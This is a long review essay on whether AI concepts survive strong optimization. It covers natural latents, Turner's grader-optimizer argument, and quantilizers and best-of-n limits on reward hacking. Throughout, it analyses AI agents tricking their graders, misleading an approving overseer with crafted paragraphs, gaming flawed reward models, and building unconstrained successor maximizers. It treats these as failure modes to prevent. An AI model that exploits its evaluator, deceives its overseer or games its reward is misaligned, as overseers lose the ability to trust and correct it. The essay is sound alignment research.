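In 2020 the hypothesis rested mainly on examples. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one mind can be sure that another mind's model contains its concept. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Under a condition called mediation, each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once the agent knows the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

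Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out its value. Temperature is approximately natural for a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the details of one chunk barely help them predict the details of a distant one.

If Alice's latent is natural, its value is a function of whichever latent Bob uses. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's latent can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is independent of itself given Bob's latent. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Bob's latent must fix the value of Alice's.

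Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. He can equally use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorems don't guarantee that a natural latent exists. They apply only to minds that make the same predictions about the two parts and whose latents fully explain how the parts are connected. Within those limits, they rigorously solve part of the identification problem, because Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob's internal design.

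A weaker, "stochastic" version of naturalness covers more cases. For example, cold weather may both fog a mirror and cause goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from their skin, but still doesn't know it exactly. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove that wherever there is a latent like the temperature, there is also one that either observation roughly determines, such as whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror. But one step of their proof turned out to be invalid.

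In August 2026 Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof, produced with the help of language models, that the total error of the second latent is at most 1,771 times that of the first. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2. With a factor of 2, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to no more than 0.02 bits, but the proved factor of 96 allows 0.96 bits, which is almost all the uncertainty there can be about a yes-or-no question.

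### Whether the guarantees survive a search for extreme cases

Interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and the theorems measure the error as an average over the cases the agents expect. An example from Wentworth and Lorell shows how a small average error can hide larger errors in particular cases. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match, and someone who knows how many heads came up in one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result in the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

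Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For a perfectly fair coin, knowing the bias doesn't help predict which side will come up more often, so the uncertainty is a full bit. Someone who searched many coins for the most evenly balanced one would therefore find the coin for which the guarantee is least informative.

Best-of-n selection makes any case at most n times as likely, so it can multiply the average error by at most n. An average error of 0.12 bits could exceed one bit after choosing among nine coins, and the bound would then be uninformative. A useful guarantee for a yes-or-no concept when choosing among a billion cases would require an original error well below a billionth of a bit. An error of exactly zero stays zero however hard someone selects among cases the agents considered possible.

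But a planner can also change which cases occur. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, considers a related problem, in which agents' predictions agree only approximately. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each strings of 1,000 random bits. They are normally unrelated, but with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, one is a copy of the other. Averaged over all cases, a constant latent is natural to within a trillionth of a bit, because the strings are almost always unrelated. Among the copies alone, the constant latent's error is 1,000 bits, and the natural latent is the whole string. A search that favoured copies would therefore produce a world in which a different concept was natural.

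The 2ε bound requires a limit on the error in every state that the agent's plans could bring about. The theorems limit only the average error in the states both agents expect, and they concern whether one latent can be translated into another, not how far a score is from the true value. They support Wentworth's view that different minds can share concepts, but they leave open whether those concepts stay correct under strong optimization.

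An agent could also have a natural concept but an unreliable way of detecting it. Someone who wants a thermometer in the corner of a room to show a high temperature can hold a flame under it. The reading is then a poor guide to the rest of the room, and the air no longer has a single temperature. An activation in a neural network is also a kind of reading. Even if it represents a natural concept and tracks it in ordinary conditions, an agent that searches for plans with the highest activation might find ones that raise the activation without bringing about what it represents.

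## The case that an agent need not maximize its concept's score

Wentworth hopes to protect a concept from strong optimization by finding a better formulation of it. Turner argued in three 2022 essays that engineers should instead stop building planners that search for high scores.

### Agents that aim at a grade

Turner criticizes a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. A grader is any procedure that takes a plan and returns a score. If the engineers succeed in training the actor for this job, its only aim is to find the plan with the highest score, whether or not that plan produces diamonds. It would therefore prefer a plan that tricks the grader into returning an enormous score to any plan the grader scores accurately. Turner calls this grader optimization.

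The term "grader optimizer" describes what a trained agent is trying to do. It doesn't cover engineers who use a grader to hand out rewards during training, because Turner thinks rewards shape an agent's habits of thought without necessarily becoming its goal. The grader could be a purely mathematical function, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while, so the agent doesn't have to tamper with a physical device. Rating plans is also fine. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

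Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He argues that checking a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to defeat it. Suppose the grader is a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years. There are so many possible plans that some long sequence of actions would impair all of their minds and make them stop early and give the plan a huge score.

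Simpler goals don't seem to help. Turner expects a powerful actor to exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry just as it would exploit a grader for human values, so he concludes that the difficulty comes from the design, not the goal. He accepts one exception: a grader that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else offers nothing to exploit. But its designers must already know the plan they want, and his claim concerns plans that people could not have specified.

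If Turner is right, some well-known proposals won't work. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, whose overseer, Hugh, rates its actions. Hugh can think in depth about each small decision, using computers, assistants and hindsight, and Arthur can advise him on how to judge better. Turner thinks adversarial inputs would be a minor problem if Arthur had few actions to choose from. But if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart Arthur to find paragraphs that mislead Hugh.

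### Two children

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the resulting boys evaluation-child and value-child.

At first they act alike. But evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother's judgments, and as he gets smarter he learns how the model works. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, and he puts a little less effort into his work. Later he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees to the left makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. This is an extreme form of the optimizer's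 curse, because the boy is looking for the model's errors on purpose.

Value-child discards any plan in which he predicts that he won't work hard. When his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite, he predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths class, so he walks off to ask another boy about the homework. He never asks how highly he would rate his own conduct. He can still make terrible mistakes. One reader imagined him learning about brain surgery and asking a friend to operate on him to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child could do something this foolish, but said that the child wouldn't be searching for plans that he overrates.

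### Values that steer the search

Turner uses "value" or "shard" for anything in an agent's mind that pushes its decisions in a certain direction in some range of situations. A person's love of candy might consist of a few thousand small rules learned from past rewards, such as "when hungry, make a plan to get candy." Someone who lost the rule "salivate on hearing the word 'candy'" would still love candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both get good grades and learn a lot.

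A value can fail badly in some situations without ruining the result. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one holiday home. If he knows this and isn't already there, he will stay away. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about every plan the actor can think of. Turner concludes that values, unlike graders, can be good enough without being perfect.

Turner also thinks that "maximizing a value", taken literally, is a "type error", which is a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. A shard is a part of the mind that influences decisions, and it need not produce a score. Turner really does like candy, but he expects that a search for whatever made his candy-related neurons fire fastest would find a stimulus that fools those neurons. He is fairly sure that his brain contains no True Name of his values, and he thinks people can care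 about things without one. In his view, people's values direct their search for plans, without any part of them searching for ways to activate those values.

An agent that can think about its own thinking can also avoid plans that would fool it. Some plan might be so persuasive that anyone who studied it in detail would give it the highest number their computer can store. An exhaustive search evaluates every plan, including this one, and picks it. A reflective agent first considers whether to study the plan. It predicts that doing so would leave it deceived and with fewer diamonds, so it thinks about something else. Turner expects agents with very different values to behave this way, since being fooled is bad for almost any goal.

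This defence depends on the agent recognizing, from a rough description, that a line of thought will mislead it before it has followed it far enough to be misled. Turner accepts that people sometimes fail at this. He also describes how one shard can fool another. For example, a desire for luxury might present buying a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, in order to win over the desire to help others. He thinks a smart enough agent would settle such conflicts by bargaining among its values.

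### Turner's planning procedure

Turner wrote some preliminary pseudocode for a diamond-making agent of this kind. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, has its world model predict the consequences, and has its diamond shard score them. A generative model, the part that comes up with ideas, then suggests five changes to the plan. The agent predicts the consequences of each change and adopts it if the score goes up. It then carries out the plan, which may itself involve running a different kind of search, and repeats the process until it is done. (The code as printed scores the old plan where it should score the changed one, so it would never adopt a change, but the notes in the code make the intention clear.)

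Suppose the suggestions include improving the agent's method of making diamonds and simulating a hostile superintelligence. If the agent ran the simulation, the superintelligence might convince it that it had found a wonderful plan. But the world model predicts that the agent would be deceived and make few diamonds. The shard scores that predicted outcome, so the agent works on its method instead.

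A search that considers only five ideas at a time can still be strong if it runs for enough rounds. If one idea in a million is a deceptive plan that scores very highly, a thousand rounds have about a 0.5% chance of producing one, and a million rounds have more than a 99% chance. The procedure is therefore safe only if the world model detects the deception or the generative model almost never produces such plans.

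Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the essays with Turner, thought the pseudocode looked like a grader optimizer because its loop keeps whatever raises the diamond shard's score. Turner replied that using a score to accept or reject plans is different from making plans about the score. To turn his agent into a grader optimizer, he would make the shard count the grader's predicted output instead of diamonds. The generative model would also change, because an agent rewarded for getting high grades will have learned to suggest things like studying the grader's code, while one rewarded for making diamonds will have learned to suggest ideas about diamonds. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman likewise differ in which plans they think of, as well as in how they judge them.

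Shah agreed that the two agents would have different ideas, but pointed out that the argument now depended on how training had gone, which Turner's comparison had left out. He also thought that a grader could do what the world model does in Turner's design, by giving low scores to plans it predicts would trick it. The designs would then differ only in how well each predicts tricks. Turner admitted that he had no precise definition separating the two kinds of agent.

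### What the diamond maximizer assumes

Turner thinks that Yudkowsky's thought experiment leaves out the kind of agent that could solve it. Yudkowsky's simplifications let the machine examine every possible plan without reasoning about itself. Turner objects that the machine would then have to score the most deceptive plans and couldn't choose to avoid them. He argues that the ability to avoid such plans protects real agents, and that removing it may well make the problem unsolvable.

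Turner doesn't prove this. He allows that some scoring functions would be safe to maximize over all plans, but he doesn't expect people to find one. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond is a plausible candidate if the machine's world model is accurate. Turner answers that an exhaustive search would also select for mistakes in the world model, but a machine with vast computing power should make fewer of them. His objection is stronger for goals such as "good outcome", which nobody can define as exactly as diamond and which engineers would have to represent with a learned concept.

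### Slightly wrong values

Shah's main reply is that people want AI to produce plans far better than typical ones, which requires selecting strongly among plans. If that selection is slightly off target, the outcome is bad. In a grader optimizer, this happens when the actor tricks the grader. In an agent with its own values, it happens when training gives the agent slightly different values than people intended. For example, the mother in Turner's story might end up with a boy who loves difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

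Shah worries about a different kind of error from the missing rule about salivating. During training, people might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward an AI for a plan that produced the pictures, and leave it with a shard that favours pictures. Or they might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had stressed that an agent's shards optimize the world hard, and Shah answered that this is what makes a wrong shard dangerous.

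Suppose a piece of quartz costs a hundredth as much to make as a diamond of the same size. An agent that wants transparent rocks can make a hundred times as many if it chooses quartz. It will do so without fooling anyone, including itself, and without ever looking for a difference between its values and its makers' values. The better it gets at comparing costs, the more reliably it will end up making no diamonds.

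Turner argues that different values need not be opposed. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't looking for places where their tastes differ. Likewise, a person fanatical about pink diamonds and another who prefers white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. He accepts that an AI that cared only about paperclips would be a disaster. The coffee example is reassuring because both people can have the drink they like. That may not be true if one of them controls almost all the resources, so it matters how far an AI's values can differ from people's before it stops leaving room for what people want.

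A reader who took Turner's side argued that using a grader creates an extra problem. Engineers have to train the actor to pursue the grader's scores and also make the grader impossible to exploit. To get an agent that values diamonds directly, they only have to make its decisions depend on diamonds. The agent then has its own reasons to improve its judgment and watch out for fakes.

Shah thought both problems arose because people can't accurately evaluate the plans a model produces. If they could, they would reward only the right plans and so instil the right values, but they would also have a grader that was hard to fool. He called this argument loose and said it could fail if an 80% solution to the evaluation problem were enough to instil values while a grader needed one that was more than 99% complete. Turner's design would then have a large advantage. Shah also saw an advantage in graders,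 because a grader can direct an agent to help people work out what they want, while someone who instils a value has to choose it beforehand.

### Who decides what counts as a trick

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI that would learn the way human brains do, objected that Turner's comparison leaves out the programmer. A programmer who wants diamonds may end up with an AI whose concept of a diamond differs from theirs. When the AI finds a clever way to make what counts as diamonds under its own concept, the programmer sees it as exploiting a loophole. The AI's habit of avoiding adversarial inputs doesn't help, because it uses that same concept to decide which inputs are adversarial.

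Reflection therefore protects some concepts and not others. If an AI's concept refers to real diamonds but its detector is fallible, the AI can recognize that counting a fake as a diamond is a mistake, so it has a reason to avoid plans that lead to fakes. If its concept only agrees with people's on ordinary stones, the AI doesn't see counting a strange object that fits the concept as a mistake, and reflection gives it no reason to avoid plans that lead to such objects.

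Byrnes also argued that Turner's objections apply only to simple graders that never change, judge plans purely by their consequences and face a huge range of unusual plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them and work as well as before, much like a person who loses one of their rules about candy. A grader could also learn as the range of plans grew, and give a plan a lower score for looking suspicious. Turner blamed the disagreement on his own unclear writing and clarified that he means agents that pursue the score as their main or only goal. When Byrnes distinguished agents that rate their plans from agents that make plans about their own ratings, as a hedonist does, Turner found nothing to disagree with. They seem to agree that an agent can safely contain a grader, but a programmer would still need a way to give it the right idea of a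 diamond.

Byrnes returned to that problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). If training keeps adjusting an AI's desires to fit its reward function, the AI learns to exploit the function's mistakes. If the adjustment stops early, the AI keeps whatever desires it has at that point. An AI could stop the process itself, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't come to want them. He cites Turner's diamond story as a case where this would be good. But he worries that the AI would then extend fuzzy concepts such as "human flourishing" to new situations in ways nobody intended. People can consult their moral reactions to a strange case, but Byrnes doubts that an AI would have the same reactions. One reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned in training. Byrnes calls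 the choice between stopping early and continuing "pick your poison" and has no solution.

By 2026 Byrnes's own proposals had moved closer to Turner's. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he looks for ways to keep an AI from being a ruthless optimizer by giving it motives such as honesty, helpfulness and pride in its own character. Earlier that year he had defended a version of approval-directed agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA is a training method that Christiano proposed for building them). He notes that a person can care how they would look to a cartoon character without wanting to brainwash the character into liking them. An AI with a motive like this would be guided by approval but wouldn't try to maximize it. Byrnes worries, among other things, that an AI's desires about outcomes will crowd out such motives in the long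 run.

### Whether the protection lasts as an agent gets smarter

A commenter on Turner's essays expects any sufficiently reflective agent to become a maximizer. Suppose value-child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic, where he has only recorded lessons and a grandmother who bakes him cakes. The habits he learned at school no longer help. To keep working, he has to notice that he values hard work and make it an explicit goal, which an agent can maximize. The commenter thinks a smart AI would eventually combine all its shards into one such goal, which might look very different from the original shards. Similarly, a kind person might turn their kind impulses into a single moral theory and then do extreme things to follow it.

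Turner raised a similar objection himself, in the voice of the researcher Nate Soares. The objection is that getting smarter seems to mean considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answered that an agent that cares about diamonds would foresee this and refuse to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself. The agent would then have to keep itself aligned as it changed, and Turner expects it to succeed because it would understand itself well and want to keep its values. Shah is less confident because he thinks some people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. He adds that a good grader could be just as careful, for instance by refusing to approve an upgrade to the AI unless the grader improved too.

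### What an experiment would have to show

Researchers could compare the two designs in a simulated world where they know which objects are diamonds, and where some objects that are easier to get resemble diamonds. They would use the same flawed human judgments to train one agent to find plans that a learned grader rates highly and another to value diamonds. They would then count the real diamonds each agent gets as it searches through more and more plans. Turner's argument implies that the first agent's count will eventually collapse while the second's keeps rising. If Shah is right that the two designs share one underlying problem, both counts should collapse at similar levels of error in the judgments.

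The researchers would also have to check that they had built two different agents. One participant in the debate gave the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent may seem to be seeking a coin when it is heading for the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin shows which it is doing. Similarly, researchers could change the grader but not the diamonds, and see whether an agent's plans change.

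The result will depend on what kind of error the experimenters introduce. Deleting a few of the rules an agent has learned would test Turner's claim about candy, but Shah could accept either result. Rewarding the agent for quartz would test the claim that he and Turner disagree about. Turner expects some small changes in a shard's strength to cause sudden changes in behaviour. He considers this a key source of danger and wants to find out which changes have this effect. If the agent that values diamonds still makes them when 20% of its rewards were for quartz, and the grader optimizer fails when 1% of its grader's training labels were wrong, Turner's design removes much of the difficulty. If both agents need judgments that are more than 99% accurate, engineers gain little by avoiding graders.

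A separate test could offer the agent plans that produce fake diamonds. Some fakes should be detectable with a check the agent already knows, and others should fit its concept completely even though people would reject them. If Turner is right about reflection, the agent will avoid the plans whose fakes it could detect. Byrnes's objection implies that it will carry out the other plans, however carefully it reflects.

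## The case for limiting how hard the agent searches

Turner's plan depends on training an agent to care about the right thing. Other researchers accept that the agent's concept will be somewhat wrong, and want to limit how hard the agent searches so that it rarely reaches the cases where the errors matter. They call this mild or soft optimization. In the standard example, from the LessWrong article *Mild optimization*, someone asks an AI to paint a car pink, and it paints one car and stops instead of filling the galaxies with pink cars.

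Giving the AI a goal it can fully achieve doesn't make it stop. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may paint millions more cars to raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. A satisficer, which accepts any plan above some threshold, doesn't need to do this but still might, because extreme plans also pass the threshold. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine a satisficer that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. If the first plan it considers is to make as many as physically possible, it would accept that plan. It might also accept a plan to build a second AI that maximizes the number of paperclips.

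### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that makes such plans unlikely. MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probabilities that a trusted person would take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy U and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so q = 0.01 means the top 1%. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it comes to pick whichever of the person's possible actions scores highest on U.

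*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the key property, a limit on the quantilizer's expected cost. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add to 1. This means Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost, ΣQ(a)c(a), is therefore at most (1/q)ΣD(a)c(a), or 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

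Suppose the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A 0.01-quantilizer then has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, and it reaches that limit only if all the catastrophic actions are in the top 1%. If U gives its highest score to a catastrophic action, a maximizer picks that action every time. The designers don't need to know which actions are catastrophic or what is wrong with U, because the proof holds for every cost function.

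The cost can also be the amount by which an action's score under U exceeds its true value. If this amount is never negative and averages k over the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action t times as likely as it is in the base distribution, all of U's error might lie in that action, and the strategy's expected error would then be t times the base distribution's. A quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the highest expected score possible without making any action more than t times as likely, because it makes the top-scoring actions t times as likely and drops the rest.

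The guarantee disappears if U can also underrate actions. For example, U might leave out both a doctor's occasional careless mistakes and her kindness to patients. If the two cancel out, U is accurate on average, but a quantilizer might keep the mistakes and drop the kindness. Carey proves that when hidden errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Choosing at random also helps only if the errors are concentrated among the very highest scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if the environment scattered misleading rewards at random. They are concerned with cases where the agent prefers the misleading states, the cases Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to find.

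### Best-of-n and limits on KL divergence

Best-of-100 makes any output at most 100 times as likely, so it has the same worst-case guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer. The quantilizer's choice ranks slightly higher on average, above 99.5% of the base distribution compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. Someone could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 outputs and picking one of the best 100 at random. Drawing a million and picking one of the best 10,000 at random would give the same guarantee, whereas the guarantee for best-of-n weakens with every extra draw.

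The quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. Limiting only the divergence to 4.6 nats is much weaker than quantilizing, because it limits the average change in log probability but not the change for any single action. A system could choose the one-in-a-million catastrophe 38% of the time, otherwise behave like the trusted person, and stay within the limit. It has a reason to do this if U rates the catastrophe highly enough. A KL penalty can therefore fail when U's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not vanishingly rare.

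Carey finds a similar weakness in agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and their similarity to human demonstrations. These agents tend to settle on a single action, and nothing limits how bad that action can be.

### How softer search tolerates a worse concept

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) uses the guarantee to decide how hard an agent should search. The designers measure how accurate the agent's learned values are on ordinary plans, then choose q so that the worst error consistent with that measurement is acceptable.

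In a simple version, values run from 0 to 1 and the designers can tolerate an average error of 0.05 in the plans the agent picks. If q is 0.1, they can use any value function with an average error of at most 0.005 on ordinary plans. If q is 0.001, the limit falls to 0.00005. Softer search therefore makes more value functions good enough. For a full maximizer, no limit on average error is enough, because the result depends only on the one plan that scores highest.

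Gillen's full proposal uses a probability distribution over value functions. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case value across the value functions consistent with the measured accuracy. This policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too noisy. The distribution stays fixed while the agent runs, so the agent can't become certain of a wrong target the way it does in Yudkowsky's heroin example. The drawback is that people's protests can't change its values either, unless someone retrains it.

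Proven limits on error can be far too loose. Gillen cites a proven limit of about 16% for a program that reads handwritten digits, when its real error rate is about 1.8%. An agent that relied on a limit this loose would need a q about nine times larger than necessary. Testing on examples kept out of training gives a tighter limit, but it holds only for plans from the same source as those examples.

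### Conservative concepts

Designers can also narrow the concept itself. Taylor and colleagues imagine teaching an AI to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest rule that separates them might also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule would accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers the AI has already seen, so the AI could never make a new one. A conservative concept is broad enough to allow new screwdrivers but narrow enough that they will be fairly ordinary.

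Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* considers a nanofactory that makes burritos and has atom-by-atom plans of good ones. It proposes ignoring bad examples, because strange cases lie outside the region the training data cover. If none of the approved burritos is poisonous, a rule that stays close to them can exclude poisons nobody thought to list.

"Close" is hard to define. An AI could accept only objects that every plausible hypothesis classifies as screwdrivers, but Demski's worry about incomplete lists of hypotheses also applies here. It could train a critic to tell new screwdrivers from approved ones, but the critic might reject every new one because the factory doesn't have the exact shade of paint. Or it could compare objects on a few important features, but the network that extracts those features may have adversarial examples, so a strong search could find a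 bizarre object that counts as ordinary. Conservative concepts reduce the number of strange cases a search can reach, but they don't remove the need to limit the search.

### Choosing a base distribution

Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. It must be safe to pick from at random, yet a random pick from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, the top fraction q has to be about one in a billion. If a random pick from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the upper bound on the quantilizer's probability of causing one is then 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

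Engineers also have only an imitator of the trusted person, a model learned from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that limiting an AI's KL divergence from the imitator can constrain it less than limiting its divergence from the person. When the examples leave it unclear what the person would do in a strange situation, the imitator assigns some probability to actions the person would never take. This also weakens quantilizers. If the imitator assigns a catastrophic action a probability of one in a thousand when the person's true probability is one in a million, the maximum chance that a 0.01-quantilizer takes that action rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten.

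The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. The probability left over is its chance of asking for help. This limit is at least as strong as one based on the person, but people may have to keep helping indefinitely. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero and always asks for help.

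A base distribution can also change in response to the quantilizer. One example, from a discussion of Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* (2019), is a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils get the best test scores. This limits the damage if only a fixed amount of those scores comes from drilling pupils for the test, but nothing limits it if every teacher learns the rule and starts drilling.

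### Repeated choices and loopholes

MIRI warns in its summary that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make many decisions, because small risks add up even if the decisions are independent. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A person who makes as many decisions with a one-in-a-million risk each has a 1% chance.

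The risk is greater when actions combine. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and the trusted person takes each of them one time in a hundred. The person would complete the sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time could complete it every time, because each step could make up the entire top 1% it samples from.

Quantilizing over whole plans restores the guarantee. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilization to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But quantilizing over whole plans makes the agent much weaker. If it quantilizes once over a year-long project, its result will be only about as good, judged by U, as the best of a hundred human attempts.

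A mild agent may also create something that isn't mild. A quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer, since doing so would be bizarre for the trusted person. But if the people in the base distribution routinely hand hard problems to powerful AI systems, a quantilizer may do the same. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer as its successor, and suggests penalizing plans that gain unusual amounts of power. One reader replied that quantilizers can be made stable in this respect, citing then-unpublished work.

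### Tests in games and language models

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with flawed proxies. They did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which failed in all three. In one environment, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned over and fell. However, only the hopping robot's quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments, including a pinball game that was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied. Most of the benefit therefore came from staying close to human behaviour, and selecting the best of that behaviour added little.

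The LessWrong article *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Recent work on language models has more often used pessimism, which lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model may be misjudging. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value, and designed a method that doesn't. Their penalty uses the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the chosen outputs, rather than the logarithm of that factor. If this average can't exceed 100, a system can choose the one-in-a-million catastrophe at most 1% of the time, compared with 38% under the KL limit. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of their method did not fall.

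Limiting the search can prevent a collapse, but it can't recover information that the reward model lacks. Huang and colleagues also proved that no selection method can fully make up for a flawed reward model. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a better policy makes its outputs 100 times as likely, on average, as the base model does. Then every selection method falls short of that policy by at least 0.125 in at least one case.

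Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Instead, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they lower its score. On the same kind of maths problems, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

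They also tested varied reasoning tasks that the small network had not seen in training. Ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the combined score fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best, falling only from 22.9% to 22.1%. The reward model was so poor on these tasks that its concept of a good answer was hardly worth preserving. The search was also small, since the best of 512 draws is at most 5.2 nats from the original model. The method still picks the answer with the highest combined score, so a much larger search might find bad answers that score well on both networks.

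Other results suggest that the right amount of caution varies. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), heavy pessimism wastes computing power when very high scores are rare, because the system is then unlikely to pick much better answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the value of n at which the true reward peaks. If the proxy always conflicts with the true reward, the best choice is not to select at all. Finding the peak requires measuring the true reward, which is easy for maths answers but not for "good outcome". *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models by maximizing one objective while keeping others above set thresholds, but leaves open whether this reduces overoptimization.

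### The cost of holding back

An agent that searches less hard will miss any result that only a harder search can find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict an agent's safe plans as well as its dangerous ones. It is more positive about having an agent optimize only over short horizons while overseers approve its steps, which restricts the kind of optimization rather than the amount.

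A reader of Gillen's essay expects developers to keep allowing a little more optimization, since each increase brings benefits and seems to do little harm until an increase goes too far. Gillen thinks developers would be less tempted to change a q calculated from measured accuracy than one chosen by hand, but agrees that they would still be tempted. He wants to use softly optimizing agents on limited tasks, such as running experiments, to help researchers find a more lasting solution to alignment. This would require tasks where a plan from the top 1% or 0.1% of human attempts is good enough, and developers would have to keep optimization limited until the research is finished.

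## The case that extreme outcomes have no correct answer to preserve

Mild optimization and conservative concepts keep an AI away from cases where its concept may be wrong. But a concept can only be wrong about a case that has a right answer, and some researchers doubt that human concepts have right answers for the most extreme outcomes a powerful AI could cause. If there are no right answers in those cases, an AI can't keep its concept of "good outcome" correct there, and engineers need some other standard.

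### Fooled detectors and undefined concepts

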